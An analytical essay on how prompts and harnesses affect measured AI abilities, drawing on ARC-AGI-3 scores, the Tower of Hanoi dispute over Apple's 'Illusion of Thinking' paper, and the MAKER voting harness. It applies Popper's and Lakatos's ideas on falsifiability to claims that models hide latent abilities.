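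A model that finishes a level in $a$ moves scores $(h/a)^2$ for that level, up to a cap, where $h$ is the human baseline number of moves. An unfinished level scores zero. ARC Prize stops a model after about five times the human number of moves, so a model that finished every level as slowly as allowed would still score about 4%. A score below 1% therefore means that the model left most levels unfinished. At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score of the four frontier models tested, at 0.50%.

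In the standard setup, a short prompt tells the model that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win, and that its whole reply will carry over to the next turn. The model has no tools for running code or searching the web. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% in this setup and 100% in one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) gives 79% for Claude Fable 5.2 in the standard setup.

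### What the adapted setup changed

The adapted setup was a response to a disappointing score. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had already helped settle open problems in mathematics, scored 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the problem to the model losing its earlier reasoning. OpenAI's models reason privately before they reply, and the standard setup discarded this reasoning after every move. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not why it had made those moves.

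The setup also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the model could look back on only about 42 grids, while one level of a public game takes about 50 moves.

OpenAI turned on two settings that it already used in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next. The other, called *compaction*, summarises a long history instead of cutting off its beginning. On the 25 public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

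An add-on for a game like this could give a model better access to the game, more memory, more computation, or knowledge of how to play. Both of OpenAI's settings add memory, but neither shows the model more of the game or gives it hints. The model also did less computation, because it no longer had to work out the game from scratch before each move.

ARC Prize then offered a similar setup of its own, the Provider Adapter. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores for GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, at different settings for how much it reasons:

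| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

ARC Prize doesn't average over repeated runs, so differences of a point or two mean little. The gap between the two columns is far too large to come from that variation. Extra computation can't explain it either, since the best adapted run cost less than the best standard run, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

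At the bottom of the standard column, Astra oddly did twice as well with reasoning switched off as with reasoning set to low. Perhaps the low setting hurt the model by moving some of its thinking out of its replies, which the setup kept, and into private reasoning, which the setup deleted.

### Whether taking notes is part of the ability

In the standard setup, the prompt told Sol and Astra that their replies would carry over, so they could have written down whatever they needed. ARC Prize thinks a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions, deciding for itself what to keep. On this view, Sol's 7.8% exposed a real weakness and wasn't just the result of a setup that hid its ability to learn games. Astra, which scored 62.7% in the same setup, was much better at taking notes. In one game it invented a shorthand for its plans, with entries like "extend8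 to3; retract10 to2".

Still, learning an unfamiliar game is a different ability from learning it while losing your train of thought after every move. The people who set the human baseline could remember their earlier thinking. OpenAI also trains its models with their earlier reasoning available, so the standard setup tests them in conditions they haven't practised. The adapted setup seems the fairer test of whether a model can learn these games as people do, while the standard one better tests whether a model can organise its own notes.

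Before OpenAI's investigation, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* described models that beat a level without learning the game. A tester who reads only the transcripts could easily confuse these with models that had lost their reasoning about the level. But memory wasn't the only problem. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 moves under the false assumption that a click teleported its character. The same assumption ruined its second level, and better memory would have preserved that assumption too.

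Chollet accepts settings like OpenAI's. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he rules out harnesses made for the test or containing knowledge of its format, but allows general settings available to all of a provider's customers. He admits that using different settings for different companies' models creates "a potential parity issue".

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model for the 99.9% score, while a headline in The Next Web reads *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The headline goes too far. According to ARC Prize and OpenAI, the adapter preserves and condenses the model's observations and reasoning, and contains no strategy for any game. It resembles the loop that feeds a model's written steps back to it, which Harding and Sharadin would count as a background condition. The ability belongs to Astra with a working memory,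 and Astra produced nearly everything useful in that memory.

That conclusion relies on OpenAI's description, because nobody outside the company can read the preserved reasoning. *ARC-AGI-3* points out that a model could be using tools on the provider's side without the tester seeing them, although ARC Prize says it doesn't enable any by default. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, was impressed that Astra builds explicit models of the games, but complained that little is known about how the system works.

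### Thousands of programs for one puzzle

The first ARC test, from 2019, consists of still puzzles. Each one shows a few pairs of coloured grids, usually three, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Ryan Greenblatt, in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* (2024), had a program do much of the work around the model:

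1. GPT-4o saw each puzzle as images and text, and wrote about 5,000 Python programs that might implement the rule.
2. The harness ran every program on the example pairs.
3. It picked 12 programs that came close and showed GPT-4o what each had produced. GPT-4o then wrote about 3,000 corrected versions.
4. The programs that got all the examples right voted on the answer, and the harness submitted the three most popular answers.

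This solved 50% of 100 puzzles from the public test set. Greenblatt also reported scores for simpler versions, which show roughly how much some of the parts contributed:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| 1,024 programs, simplest prompt | 25% |
| 1,024 programs, best prompt | 30% |
| 2,048 programs, best prompt | 34% |
| 5,120 programs, four prompts combined | 37% |
| The same, with about 3,000 corrections | 50% |

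Extrapolating from smaller samples, Greenblatt estimated that the simplest prompt would have needed about 1.5 million programs to reach 50%. He had no figures for a version without the written reasoning that came before each program.

This harness did much more than the Provider Adapter. GPT-4o often misread the colours in images and failed completely on grids larger than 12 by 12, so the text descriptions gave it better *access* to the puzzle. Running thousands of programs added *computation* outside the model. The prompts also contained *knowledge of the task*, since Greenblatt wrote worked examples by hand and used different prompts for puzzles whose grids change size and those whose grids don't. He spent about six days on the project.

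On the other hand, the harness had no access to the answers. A checker that picks one of thousands of attempts can supply several bits of information about the answer, but this one used only the example pairs, which every solver gets. A person would also test guesses against the examples, though GPT-4o needed Python to do it and often needed a huge number of guesses.

Greenblatt argues that picking the best of 6,000 random Python programs would not work, so GPT-4o must be learning something from each puzzle. This seems right, but it only shows that GPT-4o sometimes proposes the correct rule. Chollet describes such systems as a model guiding a search through possible programs, while ordinary code runs and checks them. The whole system, including the prompts, had the ability to solve half the puzzles. Nothing in the experiment suggests that GPT-4o would have found the answers reliably without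 the rest of the system.

### Keeping the setup and changing the model

If a high score comes entirely from the setup, a weaker model should score about as well with the same setup. ARC Prize published an extreme example, a harness that scores 100% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games without needing a model, because it replays moves that people made.

The standard setup, at the other extreme, contributed very little of its own. Opus 4.6 scored 0.50% in it, Sol scored 7.8%, Astra scored 62.7% and Fable 5.2 scored 79%. Nearly all of that increase must therefore have come from the models.

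Scores in the adapted setup are harder to compare. With OpenAI's two settings, Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, while Astra scored 97% to 100% on a hidden set with the Provider Adapter. This suggests that memory is of limited use to a model that plays badly, though the two models were tested on different games. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, Sonnet 5.5 at 72.44% and the small Haiku 5.5 at 2.82%, but doesn't label the setups. Fable's score presumably comes from the adapted setup, since it is well above the 79% Fable scored in the standard one. If Haiku's score does too, the adapter barely helps a weak model.

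Greenblatt did not report running his harness with a weaker model. *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5* used his approach with a different model but also changed the search, so its result doesn't separate the effect of the model from that of the search. The closest comparison without a language model is the winning entry in a 2020 contest on the first ARC test, which searched through combinations of hand-written operations and solved about 20% of a private set of puzzles. So search can solve some ARC puzzles when people have chosen good building blocks for it. Greenblatt's harness had no library of such operations and relied on GPT-4o to write the programs.

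### Keeping the model and removing parts of the setup

OpenAI didn't publish separate scores for its two memory settings. In the last row of Astra's results, the adapter raised the score from 35.2% to 96.7% with reasoning switched off. There should be little private reasoning to preserve in that case, so compaction, or something else in the adapter, probably explains most of the gain. Running each setting alone would be an easy way to check.

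GPT-5.6 Sol's three scores on the same public games form a rough series. It scored 13.3% in the standard setup and 38.3% with the memory settings. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, reports 95.35% with a harness called Schema, which has the model write a game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan.

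Only the increase from 13.3% to 38.3% isolates the effect of memory. Schema adds outside computation and a human-chosen method of investigation that the model might not have thought to use. It also reran the games on which Sol scored below 80, with more reasoning, and kept the better result for each. Sol clearly contributed a great deal, since it had to work out the rules of each game without Schema supplying them. But the 95.35% score with Schema is a weaker guide than the 38.3% to what Sol could do with a good memory and no other help.

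Results on public games can also depend on what a harness's builders knew about those games. Researchers at Duke University developed a harness that lets a model use Python to search its own history. With it, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but stayed at 0% on another. The first result shows that Opus could read the grids well enough to play, so poor vision didn't cause its earlier 0%. The second shows that the harness neither gave Opus a general ability to learn such games nor brought out one it already had.

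A good setup can still make up for a lot of weakness in a model. The Duck, a system from the research group Tufa Labs, won the first mid-contest prize of ARC Prize's 2026 competition, for entries up to 30 June. It uses a small open model that plays by writing and running Python. Tufa Labs later won the year's ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). That is slightly higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's score in the standard setup, but Tufa Labs used a system built for the contest, and the games were different.

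## Tower of Hanoi and the charge that no failure counts against a latent ability

OpenAI attributed Sol's low ARC-AGI-3 score to two settings, and the score rose when OpenAI changed them. Such explanations aren't always this easy to check, and some critics suspect that believers in latent ability will always find another way to explain a failure. A 2025 dispute over the Tower of Hanoi puzzle is a good test of that suspicion.

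The puzzle has three pegs and a stack of disks on the first peg, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a disk on a smaller one. To move $n$ disks, the player moves the $n-1$ smaller ones out of the way, moves the largest, and then moves the smaller ones on top of it. The shortest solution therefore takes $2^n-1$ moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

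In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested reasoning models from three companies on Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles. In Checker Jumping, two rows of checkers have to change places. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is also there. In Blocks World, the task is to restack blocks. The models had no tools and had to list every move. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 could write up to 64,000 tokens.

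Claude was almost always right with five disks. The reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks and fell to about zero with more. Near the point of collapse, the models also wrote less reasoning than they had for easier puzzles, although they had plenty of tokens left. Accuracy collapsed at about the same number of disks even when the prompt included the solution algorithm. Shojaee and colleagues found this surprising because following a method should take much less work than finding one. They suggested that current models may face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

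### Long answers and impossible puzzles

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) blamed the models' failures on the tests. Some of the River Crossing puzzles had six or more pairs and a boat that held three, and mathematicians had shown that these have no solution. Shojaee and colleagues dropped those sizes from a revised version of their paper. They pointed out that most models had already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 crossings.

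Lawsen also argued that the Hanoi answers were too long for the models' token limit. At about ten tokens a move, 64,000 tokens is enough for 12 disks, but he acknowledged that most models collapsed before nine. He suggested that models stop early when the full answer would be long. In someone else's test, a model wrote "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". This may explain some failures, but a model that stopped only to save space would leave a short list of correct moves. Shojaee and colleagues report that with eight disks, the first failure usually came at around move 40 of 255.

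Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Their accuracy was very high, though he ran only a few trials. The models evidently knew the method, or could at least recite it, since a Hanoi program is a standard exercise for students. That would explain why supplying the algorithm made no difference. But writing down the method is a different task from working through all 32,767 moves one by one. Shojaee and colleagues add that supplying the algorithm didn't help on Checker Jumping either, and that models seem to know that puzzle less well.

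Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, removed the need for long answers by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. They ran ten trials at each size from three to ten disks. Gemini still failed consistently at about eight disks and above. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse. They began to struggle at four disks, and in most trials they moved disks back and forth without breaking a rule or making progress.

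On solvable River Crossing puzzles, Gemini reliably took 100 pairs across in a boat for four. This puzzle is easier than its size suggests, because two pairs can cross together and one pair can then go back for the next. The full solution takes 197 crossings, but they all repeat this pattern. Gemini had the most trouble with five pairs and a boat for three, where this method doesn't work. Removing the impossible puzzles corrected an unfair test, but a real weakness remained on a small puzzle that needs careful planning.

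### Knowing a plan and carrying it out

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue that models fail such puzzles because they make mistakes carrying out a plan they already know. They tested this with a task that needs no planning. The prompt assigns numbers to five-letter words, and on each turn the model is given one word and adds its number to a running total. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But when answering without written reasoning, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns.

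If a model gets each step right with probability $p$, and its mistakes are independent, it has an even chance of finishing a task of length

$$H=\frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}.$$

This gives 69 steps for $p=0.99$ and 693 for $p=0.999$, so a small improvement in accuracy per step allows a much longer task. In the experiment, however, the error rate rose as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier turns that the model could see. Accuracy at turn 100 was lower when that record contained more mistakes, and somewhat below its starting level even when the record contained none. Earlier mistakes did not affect models that reasoned before answering. GPT-5 with reasoning completed more than 2,100 steps in one reply, and Claude 4 Sonnet completed 432.

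Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, tested the Tower of Hanoi again, with ten disks. They labelled the disks in random order, so a memorised list of moves would be wrong, and gave the model a rule for choosing the next disk. At move $n$, the model writes $n$ in binary and finds the last 1. Move 12 is 1100 in binary. The last 1 is third from the right, so the model moves the third-smallest disk. Accuracy still collapsed as they asked for more moves.

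They explain the collapse by small errors in the model's attention, which build up until the model writes a wrong token. From this they derive a formula for accuracy $a$ on a task of length $c$, with two numbers fitted to the data. In the simplest case it becomes

$$a=1-e^{-1/(rc^2)},$$

where $r$ is a noise rate. If $r$ is 1 in 10,000, accuracy is 98% at 50 steps, 63% at 100 and 6% at 400. The full formula matched nearly all of their results across eight tasks and three models. A curve with two adjustable numbers can fit many kinds of decline, so the match is only moderate evidence for their explanation. But it does show that accuracy can collapse without any size at which the model stops reasoning.

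*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models, including GPT-5 Pro, on nine puzzles. It treats an abrupt collapse as a sign that a model relies on rough shortcuts, on the grounds that real algorithmic reasoning should get worse gradually. But a solver that knows the algorithm perfectly can also collapse abruptly if it makes occasional slips. If it got 99.5% of moves right, it would finish 73% of Hanoi puzzles with six disks, 28% with eight and under 1% with ten.

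One of Apple's results is harder to explain as small errors. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but made its first mistake before move 50 with twelve. If each move had the same small chance of error, the number of disks wouldn't affect how soon the first mistake came. Claude probably wasn't applying one procedure in the same way to both puzzles.

### A million moves without a mistake

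In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) got GPT-4.1 mini, a fairly small model, to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Their harness, MAKER, calls the model separately for every move. Each prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model replies with the next move and the resulting position. MAKER discards replies that are badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because these are more often wrong. It keeps sampling until one answer is three votes ahead of every other, then puts the new position into the next prompt.

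Suppose that each reply is right with probability $p$, and that all the wrong replies agree with one another, which is the worst case. A rule that waits for a lead of $k$ votes then picks the right move with probability

$$\frac{p^k}{p^k+(1-p)^k}.$$

GPT-4.1 mini made a mistake in roughly one in a thousand short replies. At exactly that rate, its chance of finishing the whole puzzle without voting would be about 1 in $10^{456}$. Requiring an answer to lead by two votes would raise the chance to 35%, and requiring a lead of three would raise it to 99.9%. All the votes come from the model, so voting adds no outside information about the right move. Voting works only if the model already gives the right answer more often than any wrong one.

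Meyerson and colleagues supplied the plan themselves, by putting the strategy in every prompt and deciding beforehand that one step meant one move. They say they were testing *execution* and not *insight*, by which they mean coming up with a strategy, and they note that models usually suggest this same strategy when nobody gives them one. A well-known rule for an even number of disks is to alternate between moving the smallest disk one peg to the right (or from the third peg back to the first) and making the only legal move that doesn't involve it. Anyone who can follow such a rule can solve the puzzle without understanding why it works. MAKER therefore shows that GPT-4.1 mini can apply a rule to a single position very reliably, but the ability to solve the whole puzzle belongs to the model and harness together.

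The experiments differ in what they gave the model:

| Experiment | Strategy in the prompt | Form of the answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shojaee and colleagues | no | all moves at once | collapse from 7 or 8 disks |
| Shojaee and colleagues | yes | all moves at once | collapse at about the same size |
| Lawsen | no | a program | very high accuracy with 15 disks |
| Dellibarda Varela and colleagues | no | a few moves at a time | consistent failure from about 8 disks |
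| Meyerson and colleagues | yes | one move at a time, with voting | 20 disks without a mistake |

Neither a strategy nor short answers were enough alone. The two together probably account for much of MAKER's success on smaller puzzles, since a model that makes one mistake in a thousand moves would solve the eight-disk puzzle 77% of the time without voting. The experiments used different models, though, so the comparison is rough. *LEAD* (2026) describes a cleaner design, in which the model gets the strategy in every condition and researchers compare one long context with a separate call for each move. The model also writes the new position after each move, so researchers can tell whether it chose the wrong move or lost track of the disks.

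### A claim that forbids nothing

A believer in latent ability has an explanation for every failure in this dispute. The answer was too long, the puzzle was impossible, the model had seen its own mistakes, or nobody had divided the task finely enough. When one explanation turns out to be wrong, the believer can offer another, because there are always more prompts, harnesses and training methods to try. If this is always allowed, no result could show that a model lacks an ability, and we would learn nothing about what a model will do from hearing that it has one.

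The philosopher Karl Popper proposed in the 1930s that a theory is scientific only if it is *falsifiable*, meaning that it rules out some possible observation. Einstein's general relativity predicted how far the sun would bend starlight, and astronomers' measurements during the eclipse of 1919 could have shown that the prediction was wrong. Popper contrasted this with the psychology of Alfred Adler. He imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another who gives his life trying to save the child. Adler's theory could explain both men's behaviour by their feelings of inferiority, so neither case could count against it.

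Popper pointed out that nobody can falsify a bare statement that something exists. No number of black ravens can disprove "There is a white raven", because a white one might be somewhere else. Harding and Sharadin's definition of a capability has the same form, since it requires only that *some* set of background conditions produce reliable success. "There is a white raven in this aviary" can be shown to be false, and so can a claim about a model's capability if it is limited to stated conditions.

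Critics of Aschenbrenner have charged that no failure counts against his comparison of GPT-4 to a smart high-school student. When GPT-4 fails at something such a student can do, he can answer that it is still hobbled. The comparison then describes an imaginary GPT-4 without its constraints, though it is persuasive because it seems to describe the real one.

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, find a similar fault in a claim about larger models. On the weak version of the scaling hypothesis, a model's prediction error falls along a particular kind of curve as developers use more computation. Researchers could refute this by finding that the error stops falling. On the strong version, new cognitive abilities appear unexpectedly as the error falls. Since this version doesn't specify which abilities will appear or when, the absence of any one of them is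 no evidence against it. They want researchers to predict particular abilities and register those predictions before testing. Their paper is about scale, but the same problem arises with hidden constraints, because someone who believes in a latent ability can respond to each failure by waiting for the next harness, just as a believer in scaling can wait for the next model.

Explaining away every failure also has a cost for the believer. Let $H$ be the claim that a model has an ability, and let $S$ and $F$ be success and failure in some test. Then

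$$P(H)=P(H\mid S)\,P(S)+P(H\mid F)\,P(F).$$

If failure would not change someone's confidence in $H$, then by the equation success must not change it either. Anyone who counts the success of the prompt "Let's think step by step" as evidence for a latent ability must accept that its failure would have been evidence against one.

A single failure may be only weak evidence against a latent ability. Suppose someone is 60% confident that a model has an ability, gives an unusual prompt a 10% chance of succeeding, and would be 96% confident if it did. If the prompt fails, their confidence should fall only to 56%. It is reasonable to give one such failure little weight, but a long run of failures with different prompts should add up to stronger evidence.

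### Good and bad excuses

Popper's criterion can't mean that one failed prediction refutes a theory. The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that nobody ever tests a hypothesis on its own. Every test also relies on *auxiliary assumptions*, for example that the instruments work. If a hypothesis $H$ and assumptions $A_1,\dots,A_n$ together predict a result, and the result doesn't occur, it follows only that

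$$\text{not }(H\text{ and }A_1\text{ and }\dots\text{ and }A_n).$$

When a model fails a test it was expected to pass, either it lacks the ability or at least one assumption about the test is false, or both, and logic alone doesn't settle which. Apple's River Crossing test assumed that its puzzles had solutions, but those with six or more pairs had none. Lawsen was right to blame the test, and anyone can check the proof without running a model.

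The philosopher Imre Lakatos asked in 1970 when it is acceptable to save a theory by changing an auxiliary assumption. He called a change *progressive* if it predicts something new and some of those predictions come true. A theory is *degenerating* if its defenders only patch it after the fact. Astronomy has an example of each outcome. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, Urbain Le Verrier kept Newton's theory and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it. In 1846 observers found Neptune within a degree of where he had calculated it would be. He later proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit. That was also a reasonable guess, but nobody found Vulcan, and general relativity explained the oddity without it.

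Raju and Netrapalli made a progressive change of this kind. Their formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. They suggested that Pro uses different methods for numbers of different lengths, whereas the formula assumes a single method. That explanation alone would only excuse the failure, but it also implied that the formula should work if Pro had to use one method. When they wrote a prompt that prescribed each step and avoided the word "addition", the formula fitted Pro's results. Their account of the errors also implied that labelling each digit with its place value would help a model attend to the right digits. With these labels, the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash multiplied more accurately than Pro did with an ordinary prompt.

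Lawsen's explanation has held up less well. The token limit should have allowed 12 disks, but models failed with fewer. His revised explanation, that models stop because they expect a long answer, implies that asking for a few moves at a time should help, but Gemini still failed when asked that way. *Lost in Context* (2026) includes Hanoi prompts for measuring "context anxiety" and how much effort a model estimates a task will take, which could show whether some models do give up for this reason. Without such evidence, continuing to blame the length of the answer is like continuing to search for Vulcan, the planet that was proposed to explain Mercury's orbit and never found.

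### The same fault in claims of absence

One success should refute the claim that a model can't do something, but a sceptic can always attribute the success to memory, or to the prompt or harness. Both explanations are sometimes correct. Qwen had memorised many of the MATH-500 problems, and when a model uses a calculator, the calculator does the sum. But if a sceptic assumes one of these explanations without checking, no success could ever show that the model has the ability.

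In Apple's paper, Shojaee and colleagues suggest that Claude does worse on River Crossing than on Hanoi because larger River Crossing puzzles are rare online. That is plausible. But if familiarity explains the successes and weak reasoning explains the failures, nothing a model does on these puzzles could show that it reasons, and the paper runs some risk of arguing this way. Puzzle size creates a similar problem. If a model solves ten disks, a sceptic can ask for fifteen, and every solver that ever makes a mistake, including a person, will fail at some size.

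Shojaee and colleagues also rule out tools, and compare a model that uses them to a student who wants to do integrals with software in a maths exam. The comparison is fair if the exam is meant to test working by hand, but it doesn't show that a model that writes and runs a correct program can't solve the puzzle.

Sceptics can test their explanations just as believers can. If a model has only memorised the moves, relabelling the disks should ruin its answers. Raju and Netrapalli's models still got short sequences right with random labels, so they weren't reciting a list, although the prompt did give them the rule. If MAKER succeeds only because people supplied the strategy, it should fail when the prompts leave the strategy out. Gemini failed on short requests without a strategy, which suggests that MAKER might fail too, but nobody has shown this for GPT-4.1 mini in the MAKER harness.

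### What to say before the test

A claim of latent ability can fail if the person making it commits to certain things in advance:

1. **The task.** It should have new test items and a rule for scoring them.
2. **The constraint.** The claim names what is holding the model back and a change that removes it without supplying part of the solution.
3. **The budget.** This covers tokens, attempts, money and the time people may spend improving prompts.
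4. **The expected gain.** It should include a score that would count as failure.
5. **Independent evidence that the constraint binds.** This has to come from something other than the failure that the constraint is meant to explain.

Lawsen's explanation could have been stated as a prediction that Gemini would solve eight disks at least 80% of the time if it had to write only a few moves per reply. If that were true, ten failures in a row would happen about once in ten million sets of ten trials. Anyone who made this prediction would have had to drop the claim that length was the constraint after the failures that Dellibarda Varela and colleagues saw. They could still believe in some other constraint, but they would have to name it and make a new prediction.

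MAKER comes close to meeting all five conditions. Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues measured how often the model got single moves wrong, and found that the rate hardly changed as they added disks. They calculated that requiring a lead of three votes would give at least a 95% chance of solving the whole puzzle, and estimated the cost. The run then succeeded. One success can't confirm a figure of 95%, but the number of undecided moves also fell from round to round much as they had predicted. One move took 18 rounds, so the errors weren't completely independent. Overall the forecast did very well, though it only covered how reliably the model would follow a strategy it was given.

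The requirement people skip most often is independent evidence. Sinha and colleagues met it by editing the record the model saw, which showed that earlier mistakes cause later ones. OpenAI met it on ARC-AGI-3 because anyone could see that the standard setup deleted the model's reasoning.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a test for a harder case, in which models can often answer questions about what another person believes but may not use this knowledge when they act. They might lack the ability, have it without using it spontaneously, or represent the belief internally without that representation affecting their actions. The experiment uses Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Researchers would alter the model's internal representation of another player's belief during the game and see whether its moves changed. If the moves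 changed, that representation must have been affecting what the model does.

### What a general ability would predict

A claim about one task can pass such a test without supporting Aschenbrenner's larger claim that constraints hold back *general* ability. If he is right, a single general-purpose change should help on many unrelated new tasks. If every task needs its own harness, the people building the harnesses may just be supplying what each task requires.

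"Let's think step by step" did fairly well by this standard because it helped on several kinds of task, though some of the gains were smaller than they looked. OpenAI's memory settings existed before ARC-AGI-3 and helped across many of its games, but the games all share one format. MAKER does worse because someone has to decide what counts as a step in each new task. Meyerson and colleagues have tried a version in which models divide up the problem themselves, with promising early results on multiplying large numbers.

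Utsho and colleagues report that models' gains on one family of puzzles don't carry over to others. This is some evidence against a single general ability, though the puzzles differ greatly in how many correct steps they require. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin note that psychologists can treat different intelligence tests as measuring something in common because people who do well on one tend to do well on the others, but nobody has shown that such tests measure the same thing in language models. They add that the lack of a good measure doesn't show that there is nothing to measure, since things were hot and cold before anyone had a thermometer.

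Even a change that helps everywhere, such as more memory or time, might add a capability instead of revealing one the model already had, so researchers would also have to test the change on weaker models.

Aschenbrenner's forecast can be checked only in part. In June 2024 he named several constraints in advance and expected AI co-workers by about 2027. He didn't say how much removing each constraint would raise the score on any given test, and he allowed that the base model might have to improve. Developers have since changed the weights along with the tools, so we can't infer from the agents of 2026 what GPT-4 already contained. Apple's suggestion of fundamental barriers is just as hard to check. GPT-5 carried out over 2,100 steps only a few months later, but on a different task, and Utsho and colleagues still found collapses in 2026.

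One could test Aschenbrenner's claim directly by putting the GPT-4 of 2024, with its weights unchanged, into a general-purpose harness from 2026 with memory and computer use, and giving it a wide range of tasks written since 2024. If GPT-4 already had most of the raw intelligence it needed, it should improve greatly on most of them. If only newer models improve, he was wrong about GPT-4, even if AI co-workers arrive when he predicted.
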